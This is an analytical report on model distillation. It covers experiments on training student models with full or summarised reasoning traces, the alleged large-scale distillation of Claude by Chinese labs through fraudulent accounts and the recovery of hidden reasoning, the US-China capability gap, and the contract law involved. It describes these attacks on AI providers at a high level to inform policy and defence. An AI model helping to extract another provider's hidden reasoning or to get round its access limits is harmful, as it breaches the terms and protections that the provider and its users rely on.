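Results improved sharply in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 and the small models it had trained on about 800,000 of R1's samples. The samples included long reasoning traces, which were missing from the 2023 students' training data. A 32-billion-parameter student based on Qwen2.5 scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, against 79.8% for R1. The ordinary chat version of the same Qwen model gets about 27%.

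DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning on the same pretrained Qwen model, without R1's samples. The model reached 47% after more than 10,000 steps. For a model of that size, training on a strong teacher's traces worked much better than the student's own trial and error. This counts against the strongest form of Beren's argument, although R1 had acquired the skill through reinforcement learning.

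A few weeks later, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed how little data such training can take. The researchers started with 59,000 questions and selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking supplied the reasoning traces and answers. The student model, the chat version of Qwen2.5 32B, improved from 26.7% to 50.0% on the AIME after 26 minutes of training on 16 chips. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, which is one more problem out of 30. Training on 1,000 randomly chosen examples gave only 36.7%, so the selection mattered more than the quantity.

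A thousand worked solutions can't contain much mathematics. The *s1* researchers suspect that the student had already learned most of what it needed in pretraining, and that the examples taught it to use that knowledge by working at length before answering. If they are right, some of the ability that seems to pass from teacher to student was already in the student. A company with a well-pretrained model might then need only a few traces from Claude. It could also do without them if it paid for reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

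### Anthropic's test with Claude Opus 4.8

These experiments mostly concern mathematics, while the agencies say the Chinese companies wanted coding and agent skills. The test closest to the dispute comes from Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026). Anthropic trained student models on reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, the model edits the project's code and passes if the project's tests then succeed.

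Xu (许) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the student model trained on full traces scored 80.4% and the one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%. That is 402 of the 500 problems against 359. If the problems are treated as a random sample, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 percentage points, so the 8.6-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of problems. Variation between training runs could add to the uncertainty.

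Opus 4.8 itself scores 88.6%, according to Faros AI's *What engineering leaders need to know about Claude Opus 4.8*, which took the figure from Anthropic's documentation. If Anthropic set up the tests in the same way, the better student solved about nine problems for every ten its teacher solved.

These scores alone don't show how much the student gained from Claude. That depends on its score b before training, which Xu does not report, along with the student's identity and the number of traces. The share of the full-trace gain that summaries also delivered is

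(71.8 − b) / (80.4 − b)

A student model that started at 40% gained 40.4 points from training on full traces and 31.8 from summaries, or 79% as much. One that started at 65% gained 15.4 and 6.8 points, or 44% as much. One that started at 75% gained only about 5 points from full traces and got worse when trained on summaries. Hiding the full traces therefore made little difference for the weakest student, which distillation improved greatly either way, but the strongest student needed them to improve at all.

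A high starting score is quite possible. In *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026), Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.6-27B scored 69.3% on the same 500 problems. If Anthropic used a similar student, summaries added 2.5 points and full traces about 11. Even then, Claude's total influence would be unclear, because Anthropic says Alibaba had already used Claude's answers to train Qwen 3.6.

Anthropic's result is most relevant to the allegation that Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered Claude's hidden reasoning from its thinking signatures. If they did, they had something like the material in the full-trace test, and the result suggests that recovering it was worth the effort. But Anthropic could produce as many clean, complete traces as it wanted. A company working through thousands of fraudulent accounts would probably get a patchier set, and its student model might perform worse.

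### Do students need the full trace?

OpenAI also found that student models given exact traces outperformed those given summaries, even after a small amount of reinforcement learning (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). It trained the students on coding and defensive security tasks for *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which it published on 20 November.

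Both companies have a commercial interest in hiding their models' reasoning, which customers pay for and often want to read. That interest doesn't justify dismissing two similar results, but Kopiczko and colleagues, at a German university and Nvidia, found something different. They trained two Qwen3 students, with 4 and 32 billion parameters, to act as agents in SWE-bench Verified and in AppWorld, a test in which an agent operates simulated everyday apps for a user.

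Their first teacher was Qwen3.6-27B, whose reasoning is visible. It attempted 90 AppWorld training tasks three times each, producing 270 records. The researchers trained the students on three versions of these records: the full reasoning with the actions, the actions alone, and the actions with a summary of at most two sentences per step. They did the same for SWE-bench with 250 records. The table gives the percentage of test tasks each student completed.

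| Student and test | Before training | Full reasoning | Actions alone | Actions and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, AppWorld | 7.3 | 29.2 | 17.9 | 34.5 |
| 32 billion, AppWorld | 11.5 | 27.8 | 25.4 | 29.8 |
| 4 billion, SWE-bench | 2.7 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| 32 billion, SWE-bench | 5.8 | 21.1 | 14.3 | 21.7 |

Summaries did at least as well as full reasoning in every row. The difference is too small to be meaningful for the larger student, whose AppWorld scores varied by six or seven points between runs. Full reasoning barely helped the smaller student on SWE-bench.

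The placement of the summary probably explains part of the disagreement with Anthropic. Kopiczko and colleagues left the student's reasoning section empty during training and put the summary after it. In tests, the student reasoned in its own way and then acted more like the teacher. They found the method depended on keeping the summary out of the reasoning section. If Anthropic put its summaries where the student normally reasons, the student may have learned to think in summaries, which would hurt it on hard problems.

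An experiment by Lù and Reddy supports this. When they cut each block of Gemini's reasoning to 500 characters, their student model did no better on web tasks than before training, and at 250 characters it did worse, completing 26.8%. Removing the reasoning entirely did less harm than either cut. They suspect the student had learned to stop partway through its reasoning.

The size of the student may matter too. Kopiczko and colleagues note that small models tend to learn poorly from the traces of much stronger ones, but a company like Moonshot trains far larger models. *TraceForge* (2026) offers some evidence that unfamiliar style is part of the difficulty. It reports that traces in the style of the student's own model family beat the teacher's own traces by 3.7 and 7.1 points when the questions and answers were held fixed.

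Training after distillation can also change the result. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that, after further reinforcement learning, students could gain as much from material easily available through an API as from the full hidden traces. OpenAI's light reinforcement learning did not close the gap, so whether it closes may depend on the amount of later training or the quality of the substitute material.

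Kopiczko and colleagues repeated their experiment with a closed American teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They used only its actions and the reasoning summaries that OpenAI's API returns, so this is the public experiment most like the alleged copying. On AppWorld, training on 270 records containing 4,218 steps raised the smaller student's score from 7.3% to 48.2% and the larger one's from 11.5% to 59.1%. The stronger teacher helped, since the same number of records from Qwen3.6-27B had raised their scores to only 34.5% and 29.8%.

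For SWE-bench they collected more data, running Luna eight times on each of 500 training tasks and keeping the 2,970 successful attempts. The smaller student's score rose from 2.7% to 27.8% and the larger's from 5.8% to 35.2%. These are large gains from a few thousand attempts by a model whose full reasoning is hidden. Both students still solved fewer than half as many problems as Luna, which scored 88.2%.

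### What 16 million exchanges amount to

At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February come to

16 million × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so this is about 0.2% of a pretraining dataset. But DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 800,000 samples, and 16 million is twenty times as many. The same sum gives very different results for the other totals that Anthropic has published:

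| Exchanges that Anthropic reported | Tokens at 2,000 each | Share of V3's pretraining tokens | Compared with R1's 800,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, February disclosure: 16 million | 32 billion | 0.2% | 20 times as many |
| DeepSeek, February disclosure: 150,000 | 300 million | 0.002% | About a fifth as many |
| DeepSeek, 14 days of July 2026: 12.1 million | 24 billion | 0.16% | 15 times as many |
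| Alibaba, May to July 2026: 151 million | 302 billion | 2% | 189 times as many |

A model gets most of its general knowledge in pretraining, and none of these companies could have replaced that stage with Claude's answers. A company would normally use such answers in fine-tuning, where 16 million exchanges are more than enough to shape how a model reasons, writes code and uses tools.

Neither comparison measures influence directly. The first ignores that good fine-tuning data affects a model more per token than web text does. The second counts every exchange as a usable training sample, though some of the traffic was grading or ordinary work. R1's samples were longer, averaging about 5,400 tokens, so the 32 billion tokens are about seven times the size of its fine-tuning set rather than twenty. The total also combines three companies' exchanges. MiniMax's 13 million were 16 times the number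 of R1's samples, and Moonshot's 3.4 million were about four times.

The assumed 2,000 tokens may be too low. With Lambert's 10,000 to 25,000, the total would still be only about 1% to 3% of V3's pretraining data, so the main conclusion doesn't change. Xu reports that Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic from distillers, which suggests either long exchanges or many more of them than the published totals include. But distillers got no answers to train on from that traffic.

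In Interconnects, Lambert compared the exchanges with the fine-tuning set for his team's Olmo 3 model, which contained 20 billion tokens. He wrote that a set ten times larger would be very reasonable, and therefore thought the traffic from Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve a model. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next major model, V4, and guessed that a small team had collected them without most of the company knowing.

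Lambert is probably right about V4 as a whole, but a small number of exchanges can matter for a single skill. The 150,000 exchanges are 150 times the number of examples in *s1*, and about 35 times the number of steps that raised the AppWorld score of Kopiczko and colleagues' larger student model from 11.5% to 59.1%. DeepSeek allegedly split its exchanges between reasoning, grading and politically sensitive questions, so each would have received only some of them. The February figure also covers only a small part of DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude.

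In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, says that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs a company can obtain and how much computing power it has for training. The word "partly" is right, because in *s1* a model trained on 59 times as much data solved only one more AIME problem. The first few thousand good examples of a skill may produce most of the improvement, in which case Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have been far less than 44 times as useful as Moonshot's 3.4 million. All those exchanges could still have been useful if Alibaba spread them over many skills or kept only the best.

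### What the student brings to it

DeepSeek's small models all learned from the same samples, but their scores depended heavily on which student model was trained. On the AIME, the Qwen students scored 28.9% with 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion, 69.7% with 14 billion and 72.6% with 32 billion. A Llama student with 70 billion parameters scored 70.0%, slightly less than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, probably because Qwen's pretraining had prepared it better for mathematics.

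The gains can also be narrow. The smallest of these DeepSeek students, which can run on a phone, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on the AIME, a mathematics exam, by 28.9% to 9.3%. But it lost to GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions, 33.8% to 49.9%, and on a coding test, 16.9% to 32.9%.

Kopiczko and colleagues checked whether agent training had side effects. After learning AppWorld from Qwen3.6-27B with summaries, their smaller student scored 73.3% on the 2025 AIME, down from 74.7%, and 73.8% on a broad knowledge test, up from 73.0%. Both changes are within the usual variation between runs. The researchers had mixed in some of the student's own earlier answers to keep its other skills stable, but its mathematics didn't improve without them either. A company that wants a better all-round model therefore has to collect answers for each skill it wants to improve, which may be one reason the campaigns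 are so large.

Students can handle new tasks within a skill they were trained on. Kopiczko and colleagues excluded every software project that appears in SWE-bench from the training data, so the students must have learned something about fixing code in general. This generalisation was still fairly easy, because the new problems had the same format and the students used the same tools. The researchers trained a separate student for each setting and did not test whether learning to operate apps helps a model to repair software. The 2023 result suggests it might not, since training on ChatGPT's conversations made the student worse at factual questions that the conversations rarely covered.

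These results are hard to apply to Kimi K3, which has 40 times as many parameters as DeepSeek's largest student. A model that large starts much closer to its teacher in ability, so it has less to gain from each example and might improve by only a few points, whereas Kopiczko and colleagues' students improved by 40. Those few points could still be worth a lot of money, because customers compare the best models with one another.

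### Whether a student can pass its teacher

None of the students in these experiments outscored its teacher on the main test. The table shows how much of the original gap with its teacher each student closed. For DeepSeek's student, the starting score is that of Qwen's chat version.

| Experiment | Test | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gudibande and colleagues, 6,000 targeted examples | Natural Questions | 20 | 27 | 31 | 64% |
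| DeepSeek, 32-billion-parameter student | AIME 2024 | 27 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 86% |
| *s1* | AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 70% |
| Kopiczko and colleagues, Luna and the larger student | AppWorld | 11.5 | 59.1 | 89.3 | 61% |
| Kopiczko and colleagues, Luna and the larger student | SWE-bench Verified | 5.8 | 35.2 | 88.2 | 36% |

The students came closest in mathematics and were furthest behind in software engineering, where a task can take dozens of steps and one bad step can spoil the rest. The larger student in the last row also reached the limit on how much text it could work with on more than a third of the problems.

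A student model might gain more ability than these results show, because the researchers mostly stopped after one round of imitation. A company can select its data so that the student learns from better work than the teacher usually produces. If the teacher solves a problem once in eight attempts, a company that can check the results can train the student on only the successful attempt, and the student may then solve such problems more often than the teacher does. A company can also take coding answers from one model and mathematics answers from another.

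A student model can also surpass its teacher through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used only supervised fine-tuning for its small models and said that adding reinforcement learning would improve them substantially. But it thought that going beyond the current limits of AI would require stronger pretrained models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Lambert points out that most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating the student's own attempts, which another company's model can't supply. A Chinese company could spend less to get close to Claude's ability by training on Claude's answers, but it would have to pay for most of the training needed to close the remaining gap.

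## Why the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed

Published measurements of how much the Chinese companies narrowed the gap differ widely, which makes it harder to judge how much of their progress came from distillation.

### How far behind

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. For example, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 in July 2025, just above the 144.6 that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored about four months earlier.

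Chinese progress then stalled. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, released in November and December 2025, scored no higher than that Qwen model. OpenAI's scores rose from 147 with o3 in April to 152 with GPT-5.2 in December.

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January 2026. Epoch AI also reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, a rate at which 8 points would take nearly seven months. Both measures of the gap can be right, because when an American company releases a much better model, the gap in points jumps at once, while the gap in months starts small and grows until someone matches the new model.

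The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a larger gap. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and put it about eight months behind. CAISI treats a model as a student with ability θ and each test question as having difficulty δ. It then finds the values that best fit the results, using

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

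where p is the model's chance of solving the question. On CAISI's published scale, 400 points multiply the odds of success by about ten. V4 scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. CAISI gives equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so a company can't raise its score much by excelling at one of them.

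The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber skills. It found that recent open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic (Clark, 2026).

In July, Kimi K3 scored 57 on a weighted average of several tests published by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), behind Claude Fable 5 with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that Chinese models lag six to eight months behind American ones, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

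Artificial Analysis changed most of its tests on 27 October and reported that the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model had grown from 3 points to 12. By early December the lead was 18 points, according to scores quoted in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, a Chinese commentary (Qi [祁], 2026). The first increase came from the new tests and the second from better American models. The top score rose from 58 to 65 with Claude Fable 5.2, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro rose only from 46 to 47.

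The gap looks smaller when expressed as a percentage, but the figure depends heavily on the choice of test. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record low of 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). On 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. Less than three weeks later, the best Chinese model was 21% below the best American one on the new Artificial Analysis index. In CAISI's results, V4 was 3% behind GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test and 55% behind on a hacking test.

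| Source | Period | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average, or 8 points |
| UK AISI | Mid-2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
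| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | Chinese and American models | 6% |
| Artificial Analysis | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 | 3 points |
| Artificial Analysis | October 2026, new tests | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 points |
| Qi | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 | 18 points |

Most of these measures show the gap narrowing between late 2025 and July 2026, but the latest shows it widening again. It had also been narrow before. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. A good explanation therefore has to cover why the Chinese companies sometimes fell back as well as why they caught up.

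### Public tests and private ones

Kratsios described distilled models as comparable to the originals only on selected benchmarks, and CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro fit that description. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Test | Availability of the questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025, mathematics | Public | 97 | 100 |
| GPQA-Diamond, science | Public | 90 | 96 |
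| SWE-bench Verified, software | Public | 74 | 81 |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | Mostly withheld | 46 | 79 |
| PortBench, translating programs between languages | Private | 44 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking | Built by CAISI from an existing training site | 32 | 71 |

There are three estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 lags. By CAISI's reading, the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report put V4 about two months behind. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* noted that DeepSeek itself put the lag at three to six months. CAISI's own estimate is eight months, based on tests it chose before seeing the results. The 17-benchmark analysis found a similar pattern for open models generally, with a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

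So Kratsios was largely right about the benchmarks, but distillation isn't necessarily the cause. The same pattern could appear without any prompts to Claude, because public test questions spread across the web and into training data, and any developer can tune a model for the tests that customers look at. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Chinese labs' approach to benchmarks makes them look a bit closer to American labs than they are, because they need the recognition.

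DeepSeek's coding ability is a clear exception. FrontierCode 2.0 is a private set of 132 coding tasks from real open-source projects, and a model passes only if the project's maintainers would accept its work. Yang (杨, 2026) reported in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 28% on it, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 25.7%, although Gemini led on the full index by 50 points to 32. Coding is among the skills that the Chinese companies allegedly took most from American models, but even if DeepSeek did learn it from Claude, its ability extends beyond well-known tests to new problems.

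### Other ways to catch up

The governments argue about two explanations, distilled data and efficient engineering. Chips, published research and talent could each have helped too.

The United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14%, according to a Federal Reserve analysis cited in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). These figures leave out some of the chips Chinese companies use. The companies rent American chips in third countries and have physically carried training data to data centres in Southeast Asia. A senior US official said in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's fastest. In January the US government also began to consider sales of some advanced chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

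Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, believe that Chinese companies' access to chips through smuggling and offshore data centres grew substantially in the six to nine months before Kimi K3. They add in *Open models recap* that Chinese companies have far fewer customers than OpenAI or Anthropic, so they can use more of their chips for training. If both points are right, the national shares overstate the disadvantage of a company like Moonshot.

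Published research helps any company that is behind. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that the companies with the most computing power developed modern language models and reasoning models. Others can replicate such advances once they know that they work, and can skip many of the experiments that failed. Lambert recounted that a Moonshot engineer attributed the company's low costs partly to the fact that it was only trying to catch up. Chinese companies can also learn from one another's open-weight models, but so can everyone else. In July, Lambert and Brand named only Chinese companies as the five leading developers of open models, so access to the same papers and weights can't be the whole explanation.

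It is harder to say which side benefits from talent. On a visit to China, Lambert and Brand found teams of 200 to 300 people, mostly in their mid-twenties, who concentrated on making one model very good. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power, and that most Chinese researchers who move to American institutions stay. Lower pay lets a Chinese company hire more people for the same money, but the company also loses some of the best researchers.

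### What each cause predicts

The five causes would leave different traces if each acted alone.

| Cause | Skills that should catch up first | Timing | Could Chinese models lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled data | Skills that American models show freely, such as coding; skills behind safeguards should lag | A few months after each American release | Rarely, unless the company adds its own training |
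| Efficient engineering | All skills about equally | No link to American releases | Yes, until rivals adopt the methods |
| Chips bought or rented abroad | Skills that need long reinforcement learning or a larger model | After new computing power comes online | Only with more computing power than the Americans, or better use of it |
| Published research and open weights | Skills with published training methods, such as mathematics | After a paper or model appears | Not through this alone |
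| Talent | Whichever skills the company concentrates on | No fixed pattern | Yes, in those skills |

The gains have been very uneven, which counts against efficient engineering as the only cause. More efficient arithmetic and smaller caches should help a model with hacking about as much as with mathematics. Leaked test questions may explain some of the unevenness, but they can't explain why Kimi K3 ranked first in front-end coding, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That ranking, reported in Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), is based on people comparing the models' work directly, so it has no answer key that could leak.

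Cyber skills fit the prediction for distilled data best. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers asked models to turn flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the best American models reached 28.5.

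The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain the shortfall. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, but a distiller has to use the public versions, which block much of this work and so would provide few good answers to copy. Moonshot may instead have put its limited computing power into other skills. K3 still did better than Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which reached only step 11, so Moonshot found some way to improve.

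A lag of about four months is consistent with both copying and independent work. AISI found GLM-5.2 closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier. That would have given Z.AI time to collect answers, filter them and train on them. But DeepSeek's R1 also passed the index score of OpenAI's o1-mini after about four months, and DeepSeek attributes most of R1's mathematical ability to reinforcement learning in its published account. A better test would track each skill separately and check whether Chinese models improve at it soon after an American model does, which overall scores can't show.

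Chinese models sometimes outperform American ones. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for it, and Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose those benchmarks, but it did not produce the front-end ranking. A model trained only to imitate one other model would rarely get such results, though one trained with both distillation and reinforcement learning could.

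Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 16 times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. The two models are only 5 points apart on Epoch's index, so Moonshot must have used its computation much more efficiently, had better data for its size, or both.

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. Epoch AI estimates that it took about as much computation to train as the Qwen3 model from July. OpenAI could train it on the output of its own best models, including their full reasoning, but it scored 139.6 and Qwen3 scored 145.3. The margins of error overlap slightly, and OpenAI may not have wanted a free model to compete with its paid ones. Still, the result suggests that access to an excellent American model to train on is not enough to explain Qwen3's score.

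### Estimates of distillation's share

The agencies call distillation "the core" of the Chinese companies' strategy, but neither they nor Anthropic have estimated how much of the companies' progress came from it.

Other supporters of a tough response make more modest claims. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, called theft through distillation "part of the reason" for rapid Chinese progress. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese labs come close to American performance with far less computing power. Just Security, which quotes both and argues for sanctions, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much any one campaign improved a model.

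Lambert puts the share lower. In February he wrote that he wouldn't call distillation crucial to the Chinese labs' fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and doubted that its effect would be easy to measure in months of lag. In July he said that samples from OpenAI or Anthropic in a niche where those companies excel could gain a Chinese lab "a few months on a specific domain". A three-month gain in one of CAISI's five equally weighted fields would reduce the average lag by a little over two weeks. The effect would be larger if a company did the same in many fields, as the agencies allege.

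Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* also argues that distillation is losing importance. Supervised fine-tuning used to provide most of the improvement after pretraining, so training on copied answers could bring a model close to the frontier. Now more of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued the opposite, that distillation matters more as reinforcement learning grows, because a strong American model can grade the student model's attempts. Lambert replied that a large training run involves tens of millions of attempts, so using Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 to grade them would be far too expensive and slow, and might work no better than a company's own grading model.

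Lambert's point about cost is weaker than it sounds. If the judge reads 20,000 tokens per attempt at an assumed $5 per million tokens, grading 30 million attempts costs $3 million. Grading long records of agents at work could cost several times as much, but a large company could still afford it. The volume is also possible, since Anthropic later attributed 151 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba. Lambert's objections about speed and quality still stand. Z.AI allegedly used Claude as a judge, but nobody has shown that any company graded a full training run this way.

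Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra and says the company also distils other models, thinks Chinese labs choose distillation mainly because it is much cheaper and easier than hiring experts to write examples. Because China has plenty of such experts, Beren expects that losing access to Claude would raise costs without stopping progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly expects a temporary setback, which would hurt independent companies more than large ones with data from their own products.

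Another argument against distillation having played a decisive role is that anyone can train on the output of an open-weight model. Lambert and Brand argue that if distillation were enough, other developers could easily have caught up with GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 by training on their output. They expected nobody to catch up through fine-tuning alone. They said this only days after K3's release, too early for a real test with that model, but GLM-5.2 had been available for longer.

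### Why the shares don't add up

These estimates would be hard to reconcile even with perfect data, because the causes strengthen one another. Reinforcement learning shows how. Under DeepSeek's GRPO method, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. Suppose it makes 16 attempts at each of a set of hard coding tasks and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The share of tasks with at least one success is

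1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15%

If the company first fine-tunes the model on a few thousand of Claude's solutions and so raises the chance to 10%, the share becomes

1 − 0.90¹⁶ ≈ 81%

The same computation now yields more than five times as many useful tasks. If better engineering also halves the cost of each attempt, a company gets almost 11 times as many useful tasks for the same money. Distilled data has saved scarce computing power, and efficient training has helped companies get more out of that data.

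This makes any single figure for distillation's share misleading. Suppose, for illustration, that efficient engineering doubles what a company can achieve with its chips, while chips from abroad and distilled data each multiply it by 1.5. Together they give 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 4.5 times the starting level, an increase of 3.5. Distillation alone would add 0.5, or 14% of that increase. But if a company with all three lost distillation, it would fall from 4.5 to 3, losing 43% of the increase. Estimates of what distillation achieves alone will therefore be much lower than estimates of what a company would lose without it.

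The causes can also substitute for one another. Where software can check the answers, a company with enough chips could train a model by trial and error instead of on worked solutions, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. Distillation probably matters most to companies with good engineers and too few chips, which describes most of the six.

### A comparison that would separate them

Brand described an experiment that would measure distillation's contribution. A developer would take one pretrained model and fine-tune one copy on answers from the latest Claude and another on answers from an open model two generations older. It would then give both copies the same reinforcement learning. The difference between the two would show how much Claude's answers had added. Repeating the experiment with twice as much reinforcement learning would show whether extra computing power makes up for using answers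 from a weaker model.

Brand doubts that a Chinese company will publish such a result, because the company would have to reveal how it got Claude's reasoning. Anthropic doesn't have that problem, so it could show how much a company gains by choosing Claude over a freely available teacher by repeating its October experiment with an extra student trained on traces from an open Chinese model, and giving all the students substantial reinforcement learning.

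Without that experiment, the main evidence will come from what happens as American companies block distillers. Z.AI's missed November release may be an early sign of a slowdown. But *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), which warns of a lag of up to nine months, cites both export controls and the crackdown on distillation, so a slowdown could come from either. Comparing companies within China would help separate the two, because the chip rules affect all of them. If Interconnected is right, Moonshot and Z.AI should fall behind Alibaba once the copying stops, though Alibaba may also have more computing power, which could produce the same result.

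The American companies are also speeding up. Qi cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably in large part because AI now helps with the research. At Epoch AI's usual rate of 14 points a year, a seven-month lag is a gap of about 8 points. If the whole frontier moved 1.9 times as fast, the same lag would be a gap of almost 16 points, even if being cut off had not slowed the Chinese companies at all.

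## Whether the alleged copying broke the law

Whether a developer broke the law depends mostly on how it got access to Claude and what it had agreed to, and little on how much its model gained from Claude's answers. No court has ruled on the alleged copying. In their executive summary, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse the six companies of violating American companies' terms of use but cite no statute. Sarah Tishler, an American trade-secret lawyer, said in June it wasn't clear whether such distillation is illegal, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*.

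### Breach of contract

Anthropic's *Commercial terms* forbid business customers to use Claude to build a competing product or service, and the ban expressly includes training a competing model. An archived version also forbids customers to help anyone else do this, and limits use to the countries and regions Anthropic supports. Anthropic has similar rules for consumers. In 2025, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the regional limit to companies more than 50% owned by firms based in unsupported regions, wherever they operate. Before that, a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company might have been able to open an account in its own name, though not to train a rival model.

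OpenAI bars business customers from using its output to develop competing models, with limited exceptions. Its *Business terms* also prohibit "model extraction or stealing attacks", and its *Education terms* prohibit automated collection of output and bypassing the service's restrictions. As early as March 2023, OpenAI (2023) limited use to supported countries and banned the sale of API keys without its consent. Google's terms for the Gemini API bar customers from using it to develop competing models and limit the API to listed regions, which exclude mainland China.

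To win a contract case in the United States, a provider must show that it had a contract with the defendant, that it kept its side of the contract, and that the defendant's breach caused it a loss. If the accusations are true, the breach is easy to show, but it is harder to show who made the contract. A DeepSeek employee who opens a Claude account accepts the terms, even under a false name. If DeepSeek buys access from a transfer station, the reseller is the one that accepted them. Anthropic could then sue DeepSeek for inducing the reseller to break its contract. It would have to prove that DeepSeek knew about the terms, which should not be difficult for traffic in July 2026, because Anthropic had publicly accused the company of violating them five months earlier.

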